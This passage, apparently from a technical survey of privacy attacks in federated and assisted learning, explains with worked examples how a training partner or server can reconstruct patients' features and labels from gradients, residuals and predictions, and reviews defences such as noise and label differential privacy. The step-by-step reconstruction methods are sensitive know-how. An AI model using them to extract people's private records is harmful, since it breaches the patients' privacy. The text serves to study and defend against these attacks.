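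Hu and colleagues prove the general rule for logistic regression on vertically partitioned data. If a batch has no more people than the receiving party has features, that party can almost surely work out every person's weight. An intercept counts as one more feature, since its gradient is the sum of the weights. The proof assumes the features come from a continuous distribution. With yes/no features, Alice may hold identical records for two patients, in which case she learns only the sum of their weights.

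This condition often fails in practice. Hu and colleagues use batches of 256 people in their experiments. One of their data sets describes credit card clients with 23 features divided between the two parties, so neither party has nearly enough features to split the sum. But Hu and colleagues point out that if the numbers of features aren't public, Alice can get around the limit by claiming to have more features than she does and filling the extra columns with random numbers. Each extra column gives her another equation.

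### From the weights to Bob's feature

Once Alice has the weights, she can find Bob's fitted values by subtraction. Suppose the two patients' labels are 2.5 and 7, and Alice's coefficients are 1 and 0.5, so she contributes 2 and 3.5 to the predictions. With squared error, each weight is the prediction minus the label, so the predictions are $2.5 + 0.5 = 3$ and $7 - 1.5 = 5.5$. Bob's fitted values are therefore 1 for the first patient and 2 for the second.

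Logistic regression works almost the same way. The protocol that Hu and colleagues analyse replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, because its encryption can't compute exponentials. With labels coded as $-1$ and $1$, a person's weight is then $(F_i - 2y_i)/4$. Alice knows $y_i$ and her own part of $F_i$, so she can again solve for Bob's part. Encrypted protocols of this kind (covered in a later section) give each party the finished gradient in readable form.

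If Bob has only one feature, Alice can then recover its values up to sign. In the example, his value for the first patient is $b_1$, and both sides take gradient steps on the same two patients with a learning rate of 0.1.

1. Bob's contributions are 1 and 2. They are his feature times a single coefficient, so the second patient's value must be $2b_1$.
2. His gradient is $0.5\,b_1 - 1.5 \times 2b_1 = -2.5\,b_1$. The step therefore raises his coefficient by $0.25\,b_1$, and his contribution for the first patient by $0.25\,b_1^2$.
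3. Alice takes her own step, and her next gradient is $(7.25, 5.75)$. She solves for the new weights, 2 and 1.75, and repeats the subtraction. Bob's contributions are now 2 and 4.
4. His contribution for the first patient has risen by 1, so $b_1^2 = 4$. The two patients' values are 2 and 4, or $-2$ and $-4$.

When there are many patients, each batch gives Alice only the ratios between the patients in it. She can connect the batches if the system reshuffles the patients on every pass through the data, because patients from different batches then end up together. Hu and colleagues prove that with $m$ batches of at least two patients, she almost certainly has all the ratios after $\lfloor\log_2 m\rfloor + 1$ passes. For 10,000 patients in batches of ten, that is ten passes.

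With two or more features, the rotation described in the previous section still hides Bob's exact values, though Alice has his fitted values. Hu and colleagues report no experiments on the feature attack. Bob can split his own gradient in the same way, and the weights he finds may reveal Alice's labels, as the next section discusses.

### When the attacker doesn't know the records

Most research on gradient attacks concerns horizontally partitioned data. For example, several hospitals with different patients train one model, and each sends its gradient to a central server. The server has the model, because it sends the current version to every hospital, but it does not have the patients' features or weights.

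If the batch is a single patient, the server can find the features by division. Take one neuron in the first layer of a network, with coefficients $w$, a bias $b$ (the neuron's intercept) and output $z = w^\top x + b$ before any activation function. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} .$$

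Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the features $x$. For a patient with features $(3,1)$ and weight $-1.5$, the two gradients are $(-4.5, -1.5)$ and $-1.5$, and their ratio is $(3,1)$. The server can calculate this without the label or the model's parameters.

With both patients from before in the batch, the ratio is $(-4, -0.5)/(-1) = (4, 0.5)$. This is a mixture of their records, $-0.5$ times the first plus $1.5$ times the second, and matches neither.

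Larger batches can still give up exact records if the network uses ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. When a neuron's output for a patient is zero, that patient adds nothing to the neuron's gradient. So if only one patient in the batch activates a neuron, the ratio for that neuron is the patient's exact record. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, extend this idea to recover patients who never activate a neuron alone:

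1. The attacker computes the ratio for every neuron, which gives a list of candidate records.
2. For each candidate and each possible label, the attacker uses the model to compute what such a patient would add to the bias gradient. If one label fits the observed value, the record is genuine and the attacker has its label too.
3. The attacker subtracts the genuine patients' contributions from the gradient. Some neurons that two patients had activated now have only one left, so the attacker starts again from step 1.

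The attacker recovers unusual patients first. A patient whose features are an average of other patients' can't be the only one to activate a neuron, because at least one of those others must activate it too. After the attacker removes the unusual patients from the batch, some of the more typical ones become exposed. In one batch of 256 images, the procedure recovered 61 images in five rounds, most of them atypical, and then stalled. People with rare combinations of features are therefore at greater risk here, as they are when Alice computes leverage from fitted values.

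### Recovering a batch from the space it spans

A second approach treats the batch as a whole. Each neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of the patients' feature vectors, so the gradients of many neurons span the same space as the patients' records, provided that the batch is no larger than the number of features or the number of neurons. The attacker's problem is then nearly the same as Alice's when she knows Bob's column space, except that the attacker has to find the matrix that mixed the patients rather than the one that mixed the features.

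An attacker can again use outside knowledge to identify the right matrix. ReLU makes about half of the patients' weights exactly zero, and a wrong matrix would almost never produce so many zeros. The SPEAR attack searched for the right matrix by random sampling, which took too long to be practical with 24 records. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the sampling with an optimisation method and can handle batches several times larger.

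The table shows what the two approaches achieve when the attacker only observes. In each case the network's first layer is fully connected, meaning every neuron in it receives every feature.

| Attack | Data | Neurons | Batch size | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 128 | 95% of records |
| | | | 256 | 18% of records |
| | Smartphone motion measurements | 1,000 | 64 | 100% of records |
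| | | | 128 | 48% of records |
| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,000 | 64 | 48% of records |
| | | | 128 | 2% of records |
| *SPEAR++* | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 65 | 100% of batches |
| | | | 100 | 41% of batches |
| | | 4,000 | 150 | 100% of batches |
| | | | 210 | 7% or 77% of batches, depending on the optimiser |

In both cases, success drops sharply beyond some batch size, and for *SPEAR++* a wider layer raises that size. A malicious server can do better by changing the model before sending it out. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used a batch of similar records to choose the neurons' biases so that few patients' records activate each neuron. They then recovered every record from batches of 512 motion measurements. *ARES* (2026) also relies on a malicious server to reach large batches, but it doesn't alter the network's architecture, a change hospitals could easily notice.

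The guarantee for *SPEAR++* requires that the batch be no larger than the number of features. A batch of 150 small colour photographs easily meets this requirement, because each photograph has about 3,000 numbers. A medical table with ten features meets it only in batches of ten or fewer, so the guarantee does not cover ordinary batches of such a table. The subtraction method has no such limit, but with few features, fewer patients lie at the edges of the batch, so the attacker has fewer places to start.

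Text is easier to recover in one respect, because a language model's inputs come from a finite vocabulary. An attacker who knows the space spanned by the inputs can check which pieces of text fit into it and discard the rest, much as Alice searches for yes/no features. *SPEAR++* credits this method, which recovers text exactly, to an earlier attack called DAGER.

### Guessing the data and matching the gradient

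The methods so far depend on particular features of the network. *Gradient inversion by optimisation* can in principle target any network. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace it to *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, a 2019 paper by Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han. The attacker looks for data that would have produced the observed gradient:

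$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\; \nabla_\theta L(x^*,y^*)\bigr) .$$

Here $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the real records and labels, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. The attacker starts with a random guess for $x$ and $y$, computes the gradient for that guess, and adjusts the guess to bring its gradient closer to the victim's. After thousands of adjustments, the guess may resemble the real data. The attacker needs both the model's parameters, to compute the guess's gradient, and the victim's parameter gradient, to compare it with.

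A larger batch makes the records harder to reconstruct, because each extra record adds unknowns while the gradient keeps the same number of entries, so more wrong guesses fit. *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists eight images as the largest batch reported for the 2019 attack. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the reconstruction error with a term that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixels. A batch of 100 makes that term ten times as large as a batch of one. But the proof assumes that the function the attacker minimises has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere, which is rarely true of neural networks, so the bound is only a rough guide.

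Guo and colleagues also find that the attack works less well as training progresses, because different records then produce similar gradients. It also works less well if a hospital takes several training steps before sending anything, because the server then receives only the total change in the parameters, not the gradient of any one batch.

Gradient inversion works poorly on realistic image models. Valadi and colleagues attacked a range of modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They gave the attacker the correct labels and strengthened the attack, but still concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one." One detector became vulnerable when its normalisation layers ran in prediction mode instead of training mode.

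This conclusion is narrow because Valadi and colleagues exclude attackers who have learned from similar images what the data should look like, as well as attackers who solve for the records directly. They exclude the direct methods because these typically need a malicious server, which Guo and colleagues say also makes them easy to detect. But the attacks in the table need only an honest server that looks at what it receives, so the hospitals have nothing to detect. Taking several training steps before reporting doesn't always stop these attacks either. In one *SPEAR++* test, hospitals went through 150 images 15 times in batches of 30 before reporting the change, and the attack still recovered 92% of the image sets, by a looser standard than in the table.

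The direct attacks also have strict conditions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested freshly initialised networks and a single gradient step, and left networks that begin with convolutional layers to future work. Most modern image models begin with such layers or something similar. But networks for tables of patient data usually begin with a fully connected layer, so in this respect they are closer to the vulnerable cases than image models are. Valadi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their findings apply to other kinds of data.

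The uncertainty has affected at least one medical project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a joint model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the model parameters the providers exchanged might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, and there was, and still is, much less evidence about gradient inversion for tables than for images.

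### Attacks on vertical training

Jin and colleagues apply gradient inversion to vertically partitioned data. Their attack, CAFE, overcomes the limit on batch size by combining many batches. The attacker is a coordinating server that sees the model's parameters and gradients. It also knows who is in each batch, because in vertical learning someone has to tell all parties which people to use.

If the model doesn't change between batches, each person has the same weight in every batch they appear in. Suppose there are three patients, and the server sees the bias gradient for each pair. It can then work out each patient's weight without knowing any features. If the gradient is $-1$ for patients 1 and 2, $0.5$ for patients 2 and 3, and $2.5$ for patients 1 and 3, the three gradients add up to 2. This sum counts every patient's weight twice, so the three weights add up to 1. Patient 3's weight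 is then $1 - (-1) = 2$, patient 1's is $0.5$, and patient 2's is $-1.5$.

CAFE does this on a larger scale:

1. From the bias gradients of many batches, the server solves for each person's weight at every neuron of the first fully connected layer.
2. Using these weights and the gradients for the layer's coefficients, it solves for each person's inputs to the layer.
3. If other layers come first, it searches for records that would produce those inputs. In a logistic regression or a network with only fully connected layers, the inputs already are the records, and it can stop after step 2.

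Jin and colleagues' attack, CAFE, recovered 800 images divided among four parties, with batches of up to 100. On small photographs, its peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher means better image quality) was 31 with batches of ten and 39 with batches of 100, so larger batches gave no protection. The 2019 attack scored 9 on the same photographs with batches of 40.

These results depend on the model's weights staying fixed, but training changes them. When Jin and colleagues ran the attack during training, the score for the photographs fell from 31 to 25 as they raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001. On a set of larger photographs, it fell from 31 to 21 as the rate rose from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The proof for step 2 also requires the layer to have more neurons than there are people in the data. The test had 1,024 neurons and 800 images, but 10,000 patients would require an unusually wide layer.

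In *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues describe an attack that needs much less access. The attacker is an ordinary participant that sees only its own part of the model and the gradients for that part. It also knows the architecture of the whole network and has a small set of complete records, for instance 1,000, from the same population. It uses these records to simulate the joint training, then trains a second network to predict the partner's features from the changes in its own part of the model. During the real training, it feeds the changes it observes into this second network.

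On a set of online advertising records, the attacker estimated the partner's features with a mean squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.19 for a baseline. If the features run from 0 to 1, a typical guess is off by about 0.2, which is a good statistical estimate but far from exact recovery. Part of the accuracy comes from correlations between the two parties' features, which the attacker could learn from the complete records without any gradients.

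### Which attacks work on residuals

Most of these attacks need the victim's model parameters and a gradient with respect to them, and a partner in Assisted Learning has neither. A partner in Gradient Assisted Learning also lacks both, despite the method's name, because the parties exchange pseudo-residuals, not parameter gradients.

In an unencrypted split network, Bob also computes his parameter gradient himself, so Alice never sees it. The CAFE attack works only if a coordinator collects parameters and gradients from everyone. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that the party with the labels is often also the coordinator, so Bob should check what his software uploads.

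| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where it is available | Does it work on residual exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a summed gradient (Hu and colleagues) | Its own gradient, the list of people in the batch, and at least as many features as people | Vertical logistic regression that gives each party its own gradient | No need, since Bob receives the residuals person by person |
| Recovering a single feature up to sign (Hu and colleagues) | The same, plus labels and the learning rate | The same | Only if Bob trains by gradient steps; with least squares, Alice gets the feature up to an unknown multiple |
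| Division and subtraction (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi) | The victim's parameters and parameter gradient; a fully connected first layer with ReLU | Horizontal learning in which hospitals send gradients | No |
| Recovering the batch from its span (*SPEAR++*) | The same, with a batch no larger than the number of features or neurons | The same, and some horizontal learning with several local steps | No |
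| Inversion by optimisation (*Deep Leakage from Gradients*) | The victim's parameters and parameter gradient | Horizontal learning | No |
| CAFE (Jin and colleagues) | Everyone's parameters and gradients, the batch lists, and a model that barely changes | Vertical learning with a coordinator that collects all of these | No |
| Learning from simulated training (Zhu and colleagues) | Its own gradients, the architecture, and complete records of similar people | Split networks | In principle, if Alice can guess Bob's method |

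The last attack could also work against Assisted Learning because it doesn't depend on the kind of message the parties exchange. Alice could simulate rounds of Assisted Learning on her complete records and train a network to predict Bob's features from his replies. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. The attack would be most useful when the fitting method has no simple algebraic form, since with least squares Alice can often solve for Bob's features directly.

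The mostly negative answers in the table don't make residual exchange safer. An attacker who receives only a summed gradient has to separate each person's contribution, and may fail if the batch is large. In Assisted Learning, Bob gets each person's residual from the start, and Alice gets each person's fitted value. Alice therefore starts with what the first attack by Hu and colleagues recovers, however large the batch.

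Even so, Bob would reveal more by returning his parameter gradient instead of his fitted values. For a query $q$ and a linear model that starts from zero, that gradient is $-X^\top q$. If $q$ has a 1 for person $i$ and 0 for everyone else, the gradient is person $i$'s complete record with the signs reversed. In the four-person example, the query $(1,0,0,0)$ would return $(-1, 0)$, from which Alice would learn that person 1 has Bob's first feature and not his second. She couldn't learn that from the fitted values for the same query, $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, -\tfrac13, 0)$, without outside knowledge. Alice could also solve for Bob's whole table without singling anyone out, using $n$ linearly independent residual vectors and his gradients for them.

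## What residuals reveal about the labels

Alice was the attacker in most of the attacks so far, but Bob receives messages too. When the two exchange residuals, Alice computes hers from labels that Bob may have no right to see. The formal definition of Assisted Learning treats her queries as public, so it does not guarantee the secrecy of anything Bob can infer from them.

### Yes/no labels

Suppose the label is 1 for patients who develop a complication and 0 for the rest, and Alice's current model gives a patient probability $p$ of developing one. With logistic loss, the pseudo-residual is $1-p$ if the patient has the complication and $-p$ if not. Since $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, Bob can read the label from the sign of the pseudo-residual. For $p = 0.3$, he receives either 0.7 or $-0.3$.

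The sign of a residual gives Bob the patient's label, and its size then gives him Alice's prediction. If Alice's model predicts $p = 0.3$, the residual has size $0.7$ when the label is 1 and $0.3$ when it is 0, so Bob can recover $p$ in either case. He needs no features or outside knowledge. A better model doesn't help Alice hide the labels, because the residuals get smaller but keep their signs.

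With more than two classes, Alice sends one number per class. If her probabilities are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and the second class is correct, she sends $(-0.5, 0.7, -0.2)$. Only the correct class has a positive number. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on systems where the label holder simply adds up the parties' outputs. The rule identified the labels with an accuracy of 1.00 on every data set.

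The rule is less exact if Alice fits yes/no labels by least squares, because her fitted values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patient without the complication whose fitted value is $-0.02$ has a residual of 0.02, which Bob would mistake for a yes. If the complication is rare, Bob does better to look for large residuals, since most patients who have it will have residuals near 1.

### Numerical labels

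In Assisted Learning, Alice's first query is the label minus her own fit, so Bob is missing only her fitted values. How much this hides depends on how good her fit is. Let $R^2$ be the share of the labels' variance that her features explain. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the fitted values, so their covariance with the labels equals their own variance, $(1-R^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$, and therefore

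$$\mathrm{corr}(r, y) = \sqrt{1-R^2} .$$

The correlation between Alice's residuals and her labels is 0.89 if her features explain 20% of the variance in the labels, 0.71 if they explain 50%, and 0.32 if they explain 90%. Alice therefore reveals the most about her labels to Bob when her features are weak, which is also when she has the most to gain from his help.

Later rounds can give Bob the rest. In the first four-patient example, the stays were $y = (3,1,-1,-3)$ days from the average and Alice's first query was $(1,-1,1,-1)$. The correlation is only 0.45. But in round two Bob recovers her new fitted values by subtraction, and they are a multiple of $(1,1,-1,-1)$, her only feature. Her first fitted values must be a multiple of it as well, so the stays are

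$$(1,-1,1,-1) + c\,(1,1,-1,-1)$$

for some number $c$. If Bob finds out that patient 1 stayed three days longer than average, then $c = 2$, and he has all four stays.

The same method works when Alice has $p_a$ features. The labels are $y = r + V_a c$, where the columns of $V_a$ span Alice's column space and $c$ has $p_a$ entries. If Bob has at least as many features as Alice, an honest run can expose her whole column space to him. He can then use the labels of $p_a$ suitable patients to work out everyone else's. If Alice has ten features and there are 10,000 patients, ten known labels could be enough to recover the rest.

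Gradient Assisted Learning makes the labels even easier to recover. With squared error, Alice's first broadcast gives the labels up to a constant, so Bob needs to find only one number. Diao and colleagues start from the average label in both their algorithm and their example of a bank asking other organisations for help, but their convergence theorem also holds if Alice starts from any model of her own features. Starting from her own fit would reduce the first leak to the level of Assisted Learning, with little downside. It wouldn't help with yes/no labels and logistic loss, where the sign of each residual gives the label wherever Alice starts.

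### Labels from a summed gradient

If Bob receives only a gradient summed over a batch, he first has to solve for each patient's weight, which he can do when the batch has no more patients than he has features. With exact logistic loss, the weights are the residuals with their signs reversed, so he can read off the labels. In the straight-line version that Hu and colleagues analyse, where labels are $-1$ or $1$, the weight is $(F_i - 2y_i)/4$. Bob knows only his own part of the joint prediction $F_i$, but as long as $F_i$ is between $-2$ and $2$, the weight has the opposite sign to the label, because $2y_i$ is larger in magnitude than $F_i$. For $F_i = 0.5$, the weight is $-0.375$ if the label is $1$ and $0.625$ if it is $-1$. For $F_i = 2.4$ and a label of $1$, the weight is $0.1$, and Bob would read the label wrongly.

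The rule therefore works while predictions are small, as they are early in training if the model starts with small weights. Hu and colleagues calculate how long it is safe. If every patient's feature vector has length at most 1 and the learning rate is $\eta$, one step can increase the quantity $\max_i |F_i| + 2$ by a factor of at most $1 + \eta/4$. From a zero start, this quantity is 2, and the rule is safe until it reaches 4. The number of safe steps is thus about

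$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+\eta/4)},$$

which is 28 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 277 for 0.01. Each step covers one batch, so with ten features and batches of ten, the guarantee at the higher rate covers the labels of only 280 patients.

In practice the rule can hold for longer. Hu and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 256. When the model's parameters started at zero, the rule was right for every image for at least ten passes through the data, or about 500 steps. Hu and colleagues checked only the signs of the weights and did not solve for them from gradients.

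Large random starting weights make the rule fail, but they also slow training. They don't help Alice if she holds only labels, because Bob then knows all of $F_i$ and gets $y_i by subtraction. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar attack by Tan and colleagues, who reconstruct residuals from batch gradients in vertical logistic regression.

### Gradients in split networks

In a split network, Bob receives a vector of derivatives for each patient. For a yes/no label, it is

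$$g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla h_i ,$$

where $\nabla h_i$ is the slope of Alice's top layers for that patient. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, show that Bob can often recover the label from either the length or the direction of this vector.

A vector's length helps reveal the label because models tend to be less sure about rare positive cases than about negative ones. A patient with the disease might have $p = 0.3$ and a healthy one $p = 0.05$, which makes the factors $-0.7$ and $0.05$. The slopes are about equally long in both groups, so the longest vectors mostly belong to patients with the disease.

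The direction reveals the label because the factor is negative for patients with the disease and positive for healthy ones. In the networks studied, any two patients' slopes formed an acute angle, so vectors from different groups form an obtuse angle. Bob can therefore sort the patients into two groups, and if he knows that the disease is rare, he can infer that the smaller group has it.

Li and colleagues measure success by the *leak AUC*, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recovery gives 1. On online advertising records, the leak AUC was above 0.9 for gradient length and 1 for gradient direction at each of five points in the first 500 training steps. For the direction test, they gave Bob the gradient of one known positive case. On photographs of skin lesions, the leak AUC stayed close to 1 for both methods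 throughout training.

### Completing the model

Bob can also infer labels from his own part of the network, which training has adapted to the task. Fu and colleagues call this *model completion*:

1. After training, Bob adds new layers on top of his part.
2. He obtains the labels of a few dozen people, for instance by buying them.
3. He trains the enlarged network on these labels and on his unlabelled records, for which the network produces provisional labels.

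With 70 known labels, this reached an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 on a set of medical images with tens of thousands of training records. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. The finished network also predicts labels for people who were not in the training data. A malicious Bob can get more accurate labels by enlarging his own training steps, which makes the joint model rely more on his part.

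### What a fair test has to compare

Bob may guess labels accurately even if Alice's messages leak nothing. If the blood tests at his laboratory indicate a disease and he already knows 70 diagnoses, he can train a classifier without Alice's help. To measure what her messages add, a test needs at least two baselines. One is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which is 99% for a disease that affects 1% of patients. The other is the best accuracy Bob can reach with his own features and the same outside knowledge, without joint training. Only the improvement over both is due to the collaboration.

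Alice also agreed to part of that improvement, since she let Bob keep a trained model. A model that hasn't overfitted predicts labels about as well for new patients as for those it was trained on. The signs of residuals reveal the labels of training patients only, but they do so even when the model is wrong. If a patient has the disease although $p = 0.05$, anyone relying on the model would call this patient healthy, but Bob receives a residual of 0.95. Residuals therefore expose labels that nobody could have guessed from the patients' other records, and a fair test should report results for these patients separately.

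### Trying out every labelling

Jiang and colleagues present an attack that needs no known labels and works even if Bob sees only summed gradients:

1. Bob sorts his records into as many clusters as there are classes.
2. He lists every way of assigning the classes to the clusters.
3. For each assignment, he trains a copy of his model for one round and compares its gradient with the one he received in the first round of joint training.
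4. He keeps the assignment whose gradient points in the most similar direction and trains that copy fully.

Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, and searching them all would take an estimated three years. A faster version settles two classes at a time, needs only 190 copies, and took 82 minutes.

| Data | Classes | Copies trained | Clustering accuracy | Attack accuracy, summed outputs | Attack accuracy, split network |
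|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 2 | 2 | 92–93% | 92–97% | 92–96% |
| Loan applicants | 2 | 2 | 94% | 84–94% | 81–94% |
| Handwritten digits 0–2 | 3 | 6 | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits 0–4 | 5 | 26 | 91% | 96% | 89% |
| All ten digits | 10 | 190 | 89% | 94% | 83% |

Most of this accuracy comes from Bob's own features. With two classes, he uses Alice's gradient only to choose between two assignments, so it gives him at most one bit of information about the whole data set. With ten classes, it gives him at most 22 bits. When Bob had only one feature of the loan applicants, clustering was right 49% of the time and the attack 51%.

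The loan results also look weak against the simplest baseline, which is to always guess the more common class. That class is about ten times as common as the other, so the baseline would be right 91% of the time. Both logistic regression attacks scored lower than this, and both neural network attacks scored only slightly higher. Bob could also have matched the classes to the clusters by size, without any gradient. Jiang and colleagues report large gains over model completion, but they gave that attack no known labels, so its predictions were only guesses.

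In split networks, the attack also requires Alice's top layers and Bob's imitation of them to start with only positive weights. Networks usually start with both positive and negative weights.

### Whether Bob's layers learn the labels

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that model completion and clustering succeed largely by coincidence. They think Bob's layers mainly extract features, which Alice's layers then match to the labels. They estimated how much each layer's outputs reduce uncertainty about the labels, a quantity called mutual information. On five image data sets, the highest value in Alice's layers was 13 to 307 times the highest in Bob's.

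They also offer a proof that this information must increase from layer to layer. The proof treats the labels as the network's output, which is correct for predicted labels but not for true ones. The outputs of Bob's layers can't contain more information about the true labels than his features do. Training can only make that information easier to use.

Their main experiment changes the task so that the labels no longer match the natural groups in the images. For example, the network has to tell odd digits from even ones. Liu and colleagues rescale accuracy by the success rate of guessing, which is 10% for ten digits and 50% for odd or even. They therefore divide the second task's accuracy by five, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%. On this scale, the accuracy of model completion falls from 93.9% to 18.7%, and that of clustering from 85.5% to 17.0%.

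The table reverses the rescaling for two tasks. The last column shows how far each attack got from guessing (0) to perfect accuracy (1).

| Attack and task | Reported | Actual accuracy | Guessing | Progress from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, ten digits | 85.5% | 85.5% | 10% | 0.84 |
| Clustering, odd or even | 17.0% | 85.0% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Completion, ten digits | 93.9% | 93.9% | 10% | 0.93 |
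| Completion, odd or even | 18.7% | 93.3% | 50% | 0.87 |
| Clustering, ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 18.7% | 18.7% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Clustering, five groups of objects | 17.3% | 86.5% of 40%, or 34.6% | 20% | 0.18 |
| Completion, ten kinds of object | 29.6% | 29.6% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Completion, five groups of objects | 23.5% | 47.0% | 20% | 0.34 |

So the attacks lost only a little on odd and even digits. With five groups of objects, clustering was right 34.6% of the time and completion 47.0%, and both did better relative to guessing than on the original task. But on photographs of house numbers, clustering fell to the level of guessing on two of the three new tasks. Labels that match natural groups in Bob's features are easier to infer, as the single loan feature also suggests, but the experiment doesn't show that the attacks' success is mostly an illusion. The argument also doesn't apply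 to residuals, since Liu and colleagues found that regrouping the labels had almost no effect on the sign-based attack.

### Defences for labels

Liu and colleagues propose giving Alice more of the network's layers and Bob fewer. When they moved the cut by three layers, model completion fell from 53% to 26% on one set of photographs (CINIC-10), but only from 84% to 65% on house numbers and from 96% to 94% on handwritten digits. The joint model stayed about as accurate. However, Bob's outputs then go through fewer layers, so they reveal more about his features. This method can't be used in residual exchange, which has no cut to move.

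Jiang and colleagues suggest that Alice secretly swap the labels before training and swap the predictions back afterwards. For residuals, this means that one secret coin flip decides whether she multiplies every query by $-1$. If she does, she also reverses the sign of Bob's replies. With least squares, this doesn't reduce accuracy. But Bob can still see which patients have the same label, so if he knows one label, he can infer all the others. If one class is rare, he can infer the labels from the group sizes without knowing any of them.

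Noise hides individual labels better. With Laplace noise of scale 1, a residual of 0.7 keeps its sign 75% of the time and one of $-0.3$ keeps it 63% of the time, though Bob can average over rounds if Alice draws new noise each time. Diao and colleagues measured what such noise does to accuracy:

| Task | Alice alone | With partners | With partners and Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of intensive-care stay (error, lower is better) | 106.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |
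| Death in intensive care (AUC) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 24.2% | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Objects seen from 12 angles (accuracy) | 76.4% | 83.0% | 46.6% |

On three of the twelve tasks, including two in the table, Alice would have done better on her own. These figures don't show how many labels Bob could still read.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack after adding noise with a standard deviation above 10 to quantities of about 2, and the sign rule did no better than guessing. Their digit model still reached over 90% accuracy in most settings because the gradient averages the noise over 256 people. Bob could also average the noise, which Hu and colleagues did not test. He sees each person once per pass, so averaging over 30 passes would shrink the noise by a factor of about 5.5.

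In split networks, the direction of the noise matters. Li and colleagues added noise equally in all directions to gradients with 1,600 entries. Even when its total variance was more than 20 times the squared length of the largest gradient in the batch, the leak AUC for direction stayed above 0.9. This is because the labels mainly affect one direction, which gets only 1/1,600 of that variance. Their method, Marvell, puts more noise along the line between the two classes' average gradients and chooses the amounts that best hide the labels for a given total. It reduced the leak AUC to about 0.5 at its strongest setting and almost always gave a better trade-off than evenly spread noise. Alice can't choose a direction for her noise in this way, because each residual is a single number.

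The same paper also tests a simpler method that randomly stretches or shrinks each gradient so that all have the same expected squared length as the largest in the batch. The formula adds no noise to the largest gradient, which often belongs to the patient whose label is most surprising.

Other defences alter the labels themselves. *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) expands the original classes into a larger number of artificial ones, evens out gradient lengths and adds noise. *LADSG* (2025) combines substitute gradients and anonymised labels with a check for anomalies.

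Li and colleagues reject differential privacy for this problem, including *label differential privacy*, which limits how much any one label can affect what Alice sends. They argue that differential privacy hides whether a person took part, which Bob already knows. That objection is fair for the usual definition but not for label differential privacy, which doesn't try to hide participation. Alice can achieve label differential privacy by flipping each yes/no label with a fixed probability before training and computing everything from the resulting labels. Because she flips only once, Bob gains nothing by averaging over rounds.

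For a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$, she has to flip 27% of the labels. If half her patients have the condition, she then needs about 4.7 times as many patients to estimate weak effects as well as she could with the unflipped labels. If 100 out of 10,000 have the condition, the flipped data contain 73 true cases and about 2,660 false ones, and she needs about 94 times as many patients.

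## What predictions on new cases reveal about a partner's features and model

After training, Alice asks Bob for predictions about new patients. If his model is linear, his answer for a patient with features $x$ is $x^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ holds his coefficients. Anyone who knows $\beta$ can treat the answer as an equation for $x$, and anyone who knows $x$ for enough patients can solve for $\beta$. If Alice knows neither, she faces a product that she can't split, because for any invertible matrix $A$

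$$x^\top\beta = (A^\top x)^\top(A^{-1}\beta) .$$

In Assisted Learning, though, Alice can combine Bob's answers for a new patient with what she saw in training, because he gives her one prediction from each round's model. Let the columns of $B$ be his coefficients from $p$ rounds, and suppose they are linearly independent. His training replies were $XB$ and his answers for the new patient are $x^\top B$, so the answers add one row to the table $XB$ that Alice already has.

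In the example with four people, Bob's features are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and the probes are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,0)$. Person 2's fitted values were both $\tfrac13$. If Bob's two stored models also both predict $\tfrac13$ for a new patient, that patient has the same values of Bob's features as person 2. Once Alice has worked out the training patients' values, she can work out a new patient's values without any more outside knowledge.

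Bob can instead return the sum of his stored predictions, which is all an honest Alice needs. A malicious Alice can get around this by running each probe as a separate single-round task.

### Solving for the features

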